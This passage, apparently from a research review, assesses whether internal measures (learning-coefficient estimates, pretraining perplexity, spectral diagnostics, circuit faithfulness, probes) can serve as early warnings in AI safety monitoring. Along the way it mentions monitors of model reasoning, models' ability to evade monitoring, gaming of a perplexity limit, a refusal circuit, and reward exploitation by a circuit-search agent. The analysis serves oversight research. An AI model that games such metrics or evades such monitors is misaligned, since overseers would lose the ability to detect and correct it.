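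estimate ≈ ½ × sum over all directions i of xᵢ / (1 + xᵢ)

xᵢ = τ r² μᵢ

Here μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, τ replaces nβ, and r is the typical size of the disturbances. A direction with x = 100 adds 0.495 to the estimate, while one with x = 0.1 adds 0.045. The formula therefore counts the directions that are steep enough to matter at the chosen settings. Pythia's curvatures had no clear gap between used and unused directions, so the count kept growing as τ increased, and no setting gave a natural final value.

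At one representative setting, everything beyond curvature typically contributed about 0.03% of the estimate, so for this model and task the local estimate has almost no incremental validity over a full set of curvatures. This is compatible with the earlier comparison on the regression transformer, because simple summaries of curvature can miss what a count of steep directions shows.

Ji and colleagues then compared each component's estimated coefficient with the damage caused by deleting that component. At the final checkpoint, the two had a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16.

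The results over training are less encouraging for monitoring. Changes in the count of steep directions correlated at 0.47 with changes in damage for components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows stronger along directions that the count already includes. A team watching the count could therefore miss a circuit becoming more important.

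The total curvature, which adds up steepness instead of counting directions, did better on circuit components, at 0.56. But it had poor discriminant validity, because across all components its changes correlated about as strongly with the typical changes across the whole model (0.50) as with changes in a component's own damage (0.51). It mostly followed a trend that the components shared. All 144 components also come from a single training run, so they cannot show whether the result would hold in another.

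Surprisingly, the standard sampler's estimates changed as Pythia learned to represent the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket (correlation 0.46), while none of the local measures did. An estimate from a sampler that moves too far may therefore still be useful, but researchers would have to validate it as a separate measure, because the theory of the local learning coefficient no longer supports it.

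### Complexity and dangerous properties

Even a perfect estimate would measure complexity only in a narrow sense. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1:

output = w⁸ × f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) × f₂(x)

Let f₁ return its input, and let f₂ be a huge table of random answers. The model computes f₁ when w = 1 and f₂ when w = 0. The coefficient is 1/2 for the simple function and 1/16 for the random table, because w can move further from 0 than from 1 before the output changes noticeably. The coefficient measures how precisely this model's weights must be set, which need not match how complicated its behaviour is. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived and think the two kinds of complexity may be more closely related in real networks.

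The coefficient's link to safety is even weaker. The theory doesn't imply that a deceptive model has a higher or lower coefficient than an honest one, and learning a new language could change the coefficient as much as learning to write malicious code. The estimate also depends on the data used to calculate the loss, and a dangerous behaviour that appears only on rare inputs will hardly affect the average loss on ordinary text.

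A team could instead estimate the coefficient on text about cyberattacks, much as Ji and colleagues used strings of brackets. A change in the coefficient would then be more likely to involve the relevant ability, but the team would have to know in advance which ability to look for. It would also need to compare the coefficient with the model's ordinary loss on the same text, which takes far less computation and might show the change just as early.

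## Pretraining loss and spectral diagnostics in language models

Loss on held-out text is the baseline that internal measures have to beat and the measure closest to policy use. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested it as a yardstick for limiting how capable AI models become. Researchers compute it from a model's predictions instead of its weights or activations, so it isn't strictly an internal measure, but it needs the same validation before anyone uses it as a safety signal.

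### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, 1.07, is the log-perplexity, which gives a perplexity of 2.9. On average, the model is about as uncertain as one choosing evenly among three tokens.

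Log-perplexity is the same as the pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), developers reward the model for useful work such as solving problems and writing code. The current proposals concern only the loss after pretraining but before RL.

### The case for a perplexity limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of text. On this view, how well a model predicts text is the best single measure to track. OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results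 in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

Pachocki therefore proposes shared limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that companies would not cross until they reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on superintelligence and suggested perplexity as a metric.

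Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it would reflect improvements in algorithms, which let a company train a stronger model with the same number of chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, making this point.

The case is weak where it links a particular value to a particular danger. Pachocki admits he does not know which abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. The association between 0.76 and advanced mathematics is retrospective, like most early-warning evidence on grokking, and comes from one company's models.

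### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The first is that it ignores RL. Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's own index of capability. These are the values for four OpenAI models, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

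| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These examples show that a limit on pretraining loss does not limit capability, but not that loss is uninformative. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did not have the extensive RL on reasoning that produced o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher than the other. Loss seems to track what pretraining contributes, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of the whole model. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for this, but Pachocki doesn't specify what the other measurements are or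 how much they would count.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would benefit from a high one, and they could raise it by changing the training recipe or the test format without making the model weaker. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection in a LessWrong comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is probably harder to game than most alternatives, though a company could easily sabotage its score on a known dataset. An outside body could reduce that risk by keeping the test text secret, but it would then need access to each company's base models.

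Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The shift toward RL is a prediction about how companies would behave, so data on loss can't settle it. If the shift happens and Kaplan is right about RL, a perplexity limit could make models more dangerous even if every company measured perplexity honestly.

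*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related concern from Anthropic that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train, so capability might jump once the limit rose. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to what people fear but much harder to measure than perplexity.

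### Comparing losses between models

A common limit also requires losses to be comparable across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models assign a passage the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 1,200. If one model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.92 and 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that difference is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the model that made mathematical breakthroughs, even though the two models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy.

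Differences in training data are harder to correct. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on a set of benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. On those benchmarks, better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the same is true of frontier models, much of the progress that a perplexity limit is meant to track comes from changes in training data, which also make perplexities hard to compare.

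For now, each company measures loss on its own data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that one can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

### How fast OpenAI's loss is falling

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's record for METR, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after that.

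At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five to six months, compared with about three years at the slower rate. A limit therefore gives useful lead time only if the people setting it know which rate to expect.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the change of slope, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that little changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve partly reflects catching up and should flatten. The data can't rule this out, because the 13 models come from one company and each builds on the last, so they are no more independent than checkpoints from one run.

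Measurement problems could also have exaggerated the break. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it should produce fewer tokens for the same text and a higher loss per token. Without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

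Two general indices of capability show no matching break. METR offered a hypothesis to explain this in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Perplexity measures each prediction given the correct preceding text, whereas a model solving a problem has to build on its own earlier output. Loss and measured capability have diverged over time as well as between models.

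### The log-alignment ratio

Perplexity shows how well a model predicts but not how it does so, and researchers hope that spectral measures can fill this gap. The best test on language models of a reasonable size comes from Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*. The log-alignment ratio (LAR) combines the spectrum of a weight matrix with the activations that enter it. For a matrix W with inputs X of length n,

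LAR = log_n [ size(WX) / (size(W) × size(X)) ]

where "size" is the root mean square of the entries. A model already computes WX in normal use, so the measure adds almost no computing time. Shehper and Vaswani show that it is equivalent to

LAR = 1 + ½ log_n (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …)

Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the matrix's squared singular values and qᵢ is its share of the squared size of the activations. The sum is large when the weights and the activations concentrate on the same few directions. With n = 4,096, LAR is 0.5 if both are spread evenly over all directions, 0.75 if both are spread evenly over the same 64, and 1 if both use a single shared direction.

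LAR was computed on the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. In small transformers trained on 12 arithmetic and group tasks, LAR was lower when a network had memorised its training data than when it generalised, and highest at the end of training. LAR also rose in networks that never generalised, but it ended at or below 0.65 in those networks and above 0.65 in the ones that did. Treating any rise in LAR as a sign of generalisation would therefore have given false alarms.

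LAR also gives an estimate of how many directions a network uses, n^(2(1 − LAR)). At the end of training on tasks where the networks learned to generalise, the estimate was typically within about 3 of the number found by analysing the activations directly. At memorisation it was off by about 25, so it was least accurate when a forecast would be most useful.

### Ten runs on a larger model

Shehper and Vaswani then trained language models with 3 billion weights on datasets of 200 million, 400 million, 800 million, 1.6 billion and 100 billion tokens. Every run processed 2 billion tokens, so training went through the smallest dataset about ten times but covered only a fraction of the largest. They trained one model on each dataset with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and one with Muon, a newer algorithm that evens out the spectrum of each update. Two of the Adam runs and three of the Muon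 runs overfitted, meaning their loss on held-out text began to rise.

In the runs on 100 billion tokens, LAR rose early to about 0.68 and then declined slowly. In the overfitting runs it fell much further, and its distance from the healthy run followed a curve similar to that of the gap between training and held-out loss. Two older measures of the same matrix, effective rank and stable rank, did worse. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them (1/p₁ in the notation above).

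| Measure | Separates overfitting runs with Adam? | With Muon? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | No | No |
| Effective rank | Barely | Yes |
| Log-alignment ratio | Yes | Yes |

With Adam, overfitting showed up only in the activations, so a measure computed from weights alone could not detect it. The share of activation along the top direction fell, while the top direction's share of the weights grew in every run, healthy or not. With Muon, both shares changed. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that stable rank failed there, since stable rank is the inverse of the top direction's share.

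The optimisers themselves may not have caused the contrast. The Muon runs also used weight decay, which the Adam runs did not, and a learning rate four times as high. Adam updated the unembedding matrix in both cases. Adding weight decay to two Adam runs hardly changed LAR, but Shehper and Vaswani report this check only for LAR, so the check doesn't explain why effective rank behaved differently.

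Overfitting spread the activations over more directions, as it did in Wang's experiment on a model trained repeatedly on eight examples.

### LAR as an alarm

LAR has not yet been validated as an alarm. Shehper and Vaswani suggest tracking how quickly it falls, and they report the rate per thousand steps. A threshold of 0.003 per thousand steps would separate the two overfitting runs from the other three with Adam, but it would flag all five runs with Muon, including the two healthy ones. A team would have to set the threshold separately for each training recipe, and there is only one run per setting to base it on.

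In the Adam run on 800 million tokens, LAR kept falling faster than in the healthy run late in training, but the model had not overfitted when training stopped. Shehper and Vaswani think it was approaching overfitting. They may be right, but without a longer run we can't tell whether the faster fall in LAR was an early warning or a false alarm.

They present LAR as useful when held-out evaluation is expensive, because it needs no held-out text. But in the comparison that tracked overfitting most closely, the baseline was a healthy run on 100 billion tokens, and training a second model takes far more compute than checking the loss on a few million tokens. Held-out loss shows overfitting by definition, so where held-out text exists, LAR would be worth using only if it showed a clear lead over that loss.

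### Comparing runs at equal loss

The ten runs also don't establish LAR's incremental validity, because the models are compared at the same training step, when their losses already differ. *Spectral Lens*, which pairs the effective rank of activations with the spectra of gradients, instead compares runs at equal loss, which directly tests what a spectral measure adds. If runs with lower effective rank reliably do better later than other runs that had the same loss when measured, loss cannot account for the forecast.

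Suppose a researcher records the effective rank of ten runs when each reaches a held-out loss of 3.0, and later tests how well the finished models write code. A correlation between the two would be evidence that the rank carries information that the loss does not. If the runs were not matched on loss, the correlation could arise merely because some were further along in training.

Two runs with the same loss can still differ in other ways. One may have taken twice as many steps to reach a loss of 3.0, and its weights may be larger as a result, so researchers should also compare the rank with step count and weight size as predictors. The same average loss can also hide different strengths, such as better predictions of code and worse predictions of prose. If loss on code alone would have given the same forecast, the spectral measure adds little.

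Kaplan's figures happen to provide a comparison of this kind. They show that models with equal pretraining loss can differ by more than 20 points in capability, so loss clearly leaves differences for another measure to explain. But a spectral measure taken at the end of pretraining couldn't explain differences that RL creates afterwards. Researchers would have to compute it during RL as well, and none of the ten runs with LAR included RL.

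### When spectral measures disagree

Spectral measures can also disagree with one another. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) follows four of them in the feed-forward layers of language models, the layers that process each token separately. Two are spectral entropy and the participation ratio, which is another way to count directions in use:

participation ratio = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here each p is one direction's share of the variance. The other two describe how concentrated the spectrum is in its largest values and how much the layer's nonlinear step changes it. Jha and Reagen find that this step spreads variance back over more directions, and that the optimiser strongly affects how much.

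The participation ratio squares each direction's share of the variance, so it depends mostly on the largest directions. The effective rank is based on entropy, which gives more weight to the many small ones. The two measures agree when the whole spectrum becomes flatter or steeper, but they can move in opposite directions when the largest and smallest directions change separately. Suppose one direction holds 50% of the variance and 500 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is 4.0 and the effective rank is 45. If the top direction later holds 40% and only 60 others share the rest equally, the participation ratio rises to 6.0 but the effective rank falls to 23. A researcher who tracked only one measure could therefore conclude either that the layer had spread out or that it had collapsed, depending on which measure they chose.

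Both descriptions are partly right, which is a good reason to report more than one measure and to look at the spectrum itself.

### What carries over from small networks

In both the small transformers and the larger language models, LAR was lower when a network relied on memorised examples and higher when it generalised. Truong and colleagues tested activation entropy only on small tasks, so they could not show that its pattern also holds in larger models.

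Fixed thresholds do not carry over between tasks and model designs. The entropy threshold already varied between modular arithmetic tasks, and LAR varies with ordinary design choices. For example, many language models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. When Shehper and Vaswani trained models this way, LAR peaked at only about 0.56, even in a healthy run. A team using the 0.65 threshold from the small transformers would have classed that model with the networks that never generalised.

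LAR is also insensitive to some differences that developers care about. In one comparison on 100 billion tokens, a model trained with a constant learning rate finished with a loss of 1.80, compared with 1.75 when the rate was lowered, but LAR was nearly the same. This is good discriminant evidence if LAR is meant to detect overfitting, because a model can predict worse without having memorised its data. But developers can infer little from a steady LAR about how capable a model is, let alone whether it has learned something dangerous.

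## Circuit scores: reliability, baselines and what faithfulness rewards

Losses and spectra describe a whole model or layer, so they can't show that a model has learned a particular skill. Circuit scores are more specific. To compute one, researchers pick out the parts of a network that seem to perform a task and measure how much of the behaviour those parts reproduce. Tracking this score during training might show a dangerous ability forming, if the score reflects the network and not the method used to compute it.

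### Finding a circuit by patching

Indirect object identification is a standard test case. Given "When Ann and Tom reached the station, Ann handed a ticket to", a language model should continue with "Tom". Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges carry one component's output to a later one. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still popular for this work.

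Activation patching finds the edges that matter. Researchers run the model on the clean sentence and on a corrupted one, in which Tom hands over the ticket and the right answer is "Ann". They then repeat the clean run, but overwrite the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted run:

importance of an edge = metric with the edge patched − metric on the clean run

The metric is often the logit difference, here the score for "Tom" minus the score for "Ann". An edge matters if patching it lowers the difference from 3.0 to 1.8, and probably doesn't if the difference stays at 3.0.

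Patching every edge separately takes a lot of computation, so many methods estimate each patch's effect by multiplying the change in the edge's signal by the gradient of the metric. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

### Faithfulness as recovered behaviour

To test a circuit, researchers keep its signals and replace all the others. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as

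faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a value of the metric. If the full model scores 3.0 on clean sentences and −3.0 on corrupted ones, and the circuit alone scores 2.4 on clean sentences, faithfulness is 5.4/6 = 0.9.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the values used to replace activations in the rest of the model. For a circuit in Gemma-2-2B, Seth and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 1.00 with values from the corrupted run and 0.24 with zeros. They also found a circuit in a small Qwen model that seemed responsible for refusing harmful requests. With corrupted-run values, it recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. With zeros, its output on harmful requests leaned further towards compliance than the full model's output on harmless ones. A multitrait-multimethod matrix covering several tasks would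 show how much the replacement method contributes to such scores.

A perfect score can also be only slightly higher than what random circuits achieve. The Gemma circuit scored only 1.2 times as high as randomly chosen circuits of the same size. These circuits were large. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, Seth and colleagues kept 371 of 528 components.

High faithfulness also doesn't show that a method has found the mechanism described in earlier work. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, one method scored 0.89 with corrupted-run values and 1.00 with zeros, yet its 15 top-ranked components included none of the 15 heads that Seth and colleagues took from earlier work for comparison. Some of those heads may have been further down the ranking, but the method's top components clearly differed from those identified in the earlier work.

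Faithfulness can also be a poor guide for acting on a circuit. Seth and colleagues ranked the components of a Llama model in ten ways and removed the lowest-ranked 30% under each. Rankings with higher patching faithfulness tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (correlation −0.78). This result comes from one model, one task and one seed, but it shows that higher faithfulness does not guarantee better accuracy after removal.

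### How far circuits overlap

If a circuit is a property of the network, researchers should find roughly the same one when they use slightly different example sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a date with a later year. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have an index of 0.56.

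| Change to the examples | Average overlap | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same examples with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generate a new set of examples | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling old examples changes the circuit more than generating new ones. This may be because a resampled set repeats some examples and omits others, so it contains only about 63% of the originals. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task.

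Part of the instability arises because an edge's importance varies between sentences. Even with exact patching on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was about half the mean, and with a gradient-based estimate it often exceeded the mean. Since edges are included only if their average importance passes a cut-off, a small difference in that average can add or remove an edge.

Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the data. On the date task, two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges whose answers differed from the full model's about equally often (19% and 20% of the time). They shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.09. The difference in size explains some of this, since 10 edges can overlap with 28 by at most 0.36. On indirect object identification, circuits of six and nine edges shared one edge. That comparison is less informative because both circuits gave a different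 answer from the full model 69% of the time, and there is little reason to expect circuits that don't work to share edges.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but their own average is well below that. Seth and colleagues report overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 in six models, but they compared whole components instead of edges, used only three resamples and kept most of the model. Even two random selections of 371 components out of 528 would overlap by about 0.54.

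Circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits found on different inputs in five Pythia models. When two circuits shared an edge, its importance was spread across sentence positions in almost the same way in both (average similarity of at least 0.978 out of 1). This is decent evidence that the shared edges do the same job, but it doesn't show what the unshared edges do.

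### When the more faithful circuit is worse

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this leads to the right choice. They used four tasks with published circuits and ten small models built around a known mechanism. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by comparing its output probabilities with the full model's. They then measured how often the circuit reproduced the full model's answer (or, on the date task, gave a valid year) on 100 new prompts. They compared only circuits of equal size and called a pair misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts.

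Among circuits that four automated methods found in the published tasks, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. In those pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score usually did only slightly worse, by one or two percentage points on average. One prompt in 100 accounts for a full percentage point, so sampling noise probably explains some of these reversals.

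It can't explain the results of replacing activations with zeros. Geng and colleagues swapped some edges in the published circuit for the date task for others, then compared the edited versions in pairs. Faithfulness misranked 53.4% of the pairs, about as many as random guessing would. In those pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did 25.5 points worse on average.

They attribute this to context distortion. The parts of a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes what the parts compute. For example, a head might read names correctly only when a layer outside the circuit supplies its usual background signal. Setting that signal to zero makes the head fail, although it works in the intact model. A circuit without this head may then score higher than one that includes it, even if the model always relies on the head.

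To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals to both circuits. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts, and in 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 sets per pair, so it would also help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. They acknowledge that restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not compute itself.

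Context distortion can also affect their criterion, because they measured answers on the new prompts while replacing signals from outside the circuit with values from other prompts. Two circuits can give the same answers through different mechanisms. The study therefore shows that a circuit can score higher on faithfulness while reproducing behaviour less well, but it does not show that the higher-scoring circuit has the wrong mechanism.

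This matters most when a search optimises faithfulness directly. Khadka trained an agent to delete edges from GPT-2 small, rewarding it for small circuits that stayed above a target faithfulness. Khadka then checked the circuits the agent found. Removing a circuit from the full model destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size did not work. The circuits also contained most of the attention heads that earlier studies had identified, such as 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. These checks can expose a circuit that only exploits the reward, but they are too coarse to help choose between two circuits that both pass.

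### Testing what a part computes

Interchange intervention accuracy tests a more specific claim, that a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it as the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results. Suppose both pairs match in one input, but the left pair doesn't match in a second. Copying the left pair's result from the second input into the first changes the algorithm's answer from "yes" to "no". Researchers copy the corresponding activations in the network and see whether its answer changes too.

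They first have to find those activations, which are usually spread over many units. They train an alignment map that converts the activations into new coordinates, then swap some of these coordinates between inputs and convert the result back. They adjust the map until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, so a high score may reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network has learned.

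### Control tasks for probes

Researchers studying probes met this problem earlier. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

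| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good if we ignore how much the second can memorise. Correcting for memorisation can also reverse a comparison. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

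*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an unrealistic task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so memorising is the best strategy. This is a fair reason not to treat selectivity as a measure of how much grammar a representation contains, but low selectivity is still a useful warning about the probe.

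A good control tests for the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning would help the model solve a task. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

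### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues proved that alignment maps have the same weakness in an extreme form. Under a few further assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can perfectly match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The most important assumption is that every layer preserves all the information about the input. A complex enough map can then compute the required answer from the activations and insert values that produce it.

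The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data, and it doesn't cover networks that fail at the task. The paper's experiments do include such networks. On indirect object identification, flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights.

Two checks exposed the problem. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, did not score perfectly on the untrained model. A flexible map scored low when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data. However, using only linear maps does not fully solve the problem, because networks may store some information in nonlinear ways.

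This invented example shows how to correct a score. A team uses a linear map and a flexible one to test whether a network has learned a yes-or-no variable. The team repeats the test with random, untrained maps on the same network, then with newly trained maps on an untrained network.

| | Linear map | Flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Trained network, random map | 0.54 | 0.54 |
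| Untrained network | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Gain over random map | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gain over untrained network | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The flexible map beats the random baseline by more than the linear map does, but comparison with the untrained network shows that most of this gain comes from fitting the map. The linear result of 0.80 is lower, but about 0.24 of it depends on what the network learned. The flexible map can't measure that contribution well, because its untrained baseline of 0.93 leaves almost no room for improvement, so its small gain over that baseline isn't evidence against the network.

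### What a rising score means during training

Sutter and colleagues also followed a Pythia model with 410 million weights through training. The model began to learn indirect object identification around step 3,000. Their most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the first. Simpler nonlinear maps reached perfect scores later, and the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Teams using different maps would therefore have disagreed about when the same mechanism formed. The linear map's curve is the most believable because it tracked accuracy, but for the same reason it gave little warning beyond what accuracy already provided.

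One of these curves could rise because training has made the activations easier to read, so the method fits them better. To test for this, researchers can repeat the control task at every checkpoint with the same map or probe and the same amount of data. If accuracy on random labels also rises, some of the improvement comes from the method. For circuits, the equivalent control is a set of random circuits of the same size at each checkpoint. A single untrained baseline at step zero is not enough, because the method's ability to fit can change later.

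Faithfulness is also less reliable early in training, because its denominator, the difference between the model's clean and corrupted runs, is small when the model does the task badly. Suppose noise shifts the circuit's metric by 0.05. Faithfulness changes by less than 0.02 if the clean and corrupted runs differ by 3.0, but by 0.5 if they differ by only 0.1. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) therefore warn in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that circuits from early checkpoints, where models do the task badly, are generally not meaningful. Plotting the numerator and denominator separately would show whether a jump in faithfulness came from the circuit or from a small denominator.

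The heads that make up a circuit may also change during training. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits at 154 checkpoints in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, on four tasks. They found that particular heads could weaken or stop doing a job while the model's performance held up, because other heads had taken over. The overall algorithm for indirect object identification nevertheless stayed the same. If a team scores the finished model's circuit at earlier checkpoints, a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 might mean that the ability was forming, or that it had existed for some time in other heads. Restricted loss has the same problem when it uses frequencies from the finished network.

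A new search at the earlier checkpoints can separate these cases. If it finds a different circuit that already works, the mechanism has moved. If it finds none, and removing the final circuit does more damage as training continues, the circuit is probably forming. But searching again at every checkpoint cannot replace scoring a fixed circuit. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues took the smallest circuit they could find that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance, so faithfulness stayed high throughout and changes appeared in the circuit's size and membership instead.

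Those changes need a baseline too, because resampling examples on a single, unchanging model also produces different circuits. Méloux and colleagues got an average overlap of only 0.56 this way. An overlap between two checkpoints is therefore evidence that the circuit has changed only if it is clearly below the resampling figure for the same model and task. Running 100 resamples at each of 154 checkpoints would take 15,400 searches per task, so a team would probably have to limit the check to a few checkpoints on either side of a suspected change.

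## Activation directions as warnings of bad behaviour during fine-tuning

Circuit scores need a task with a right answer, but a safety team may worry about something vaguer, such as a model becoming malicious. Researchers can now cause this kind of change on purpose by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. They can then test whether a measure computed from activations gives warning of the change.

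### How narrow training spreads

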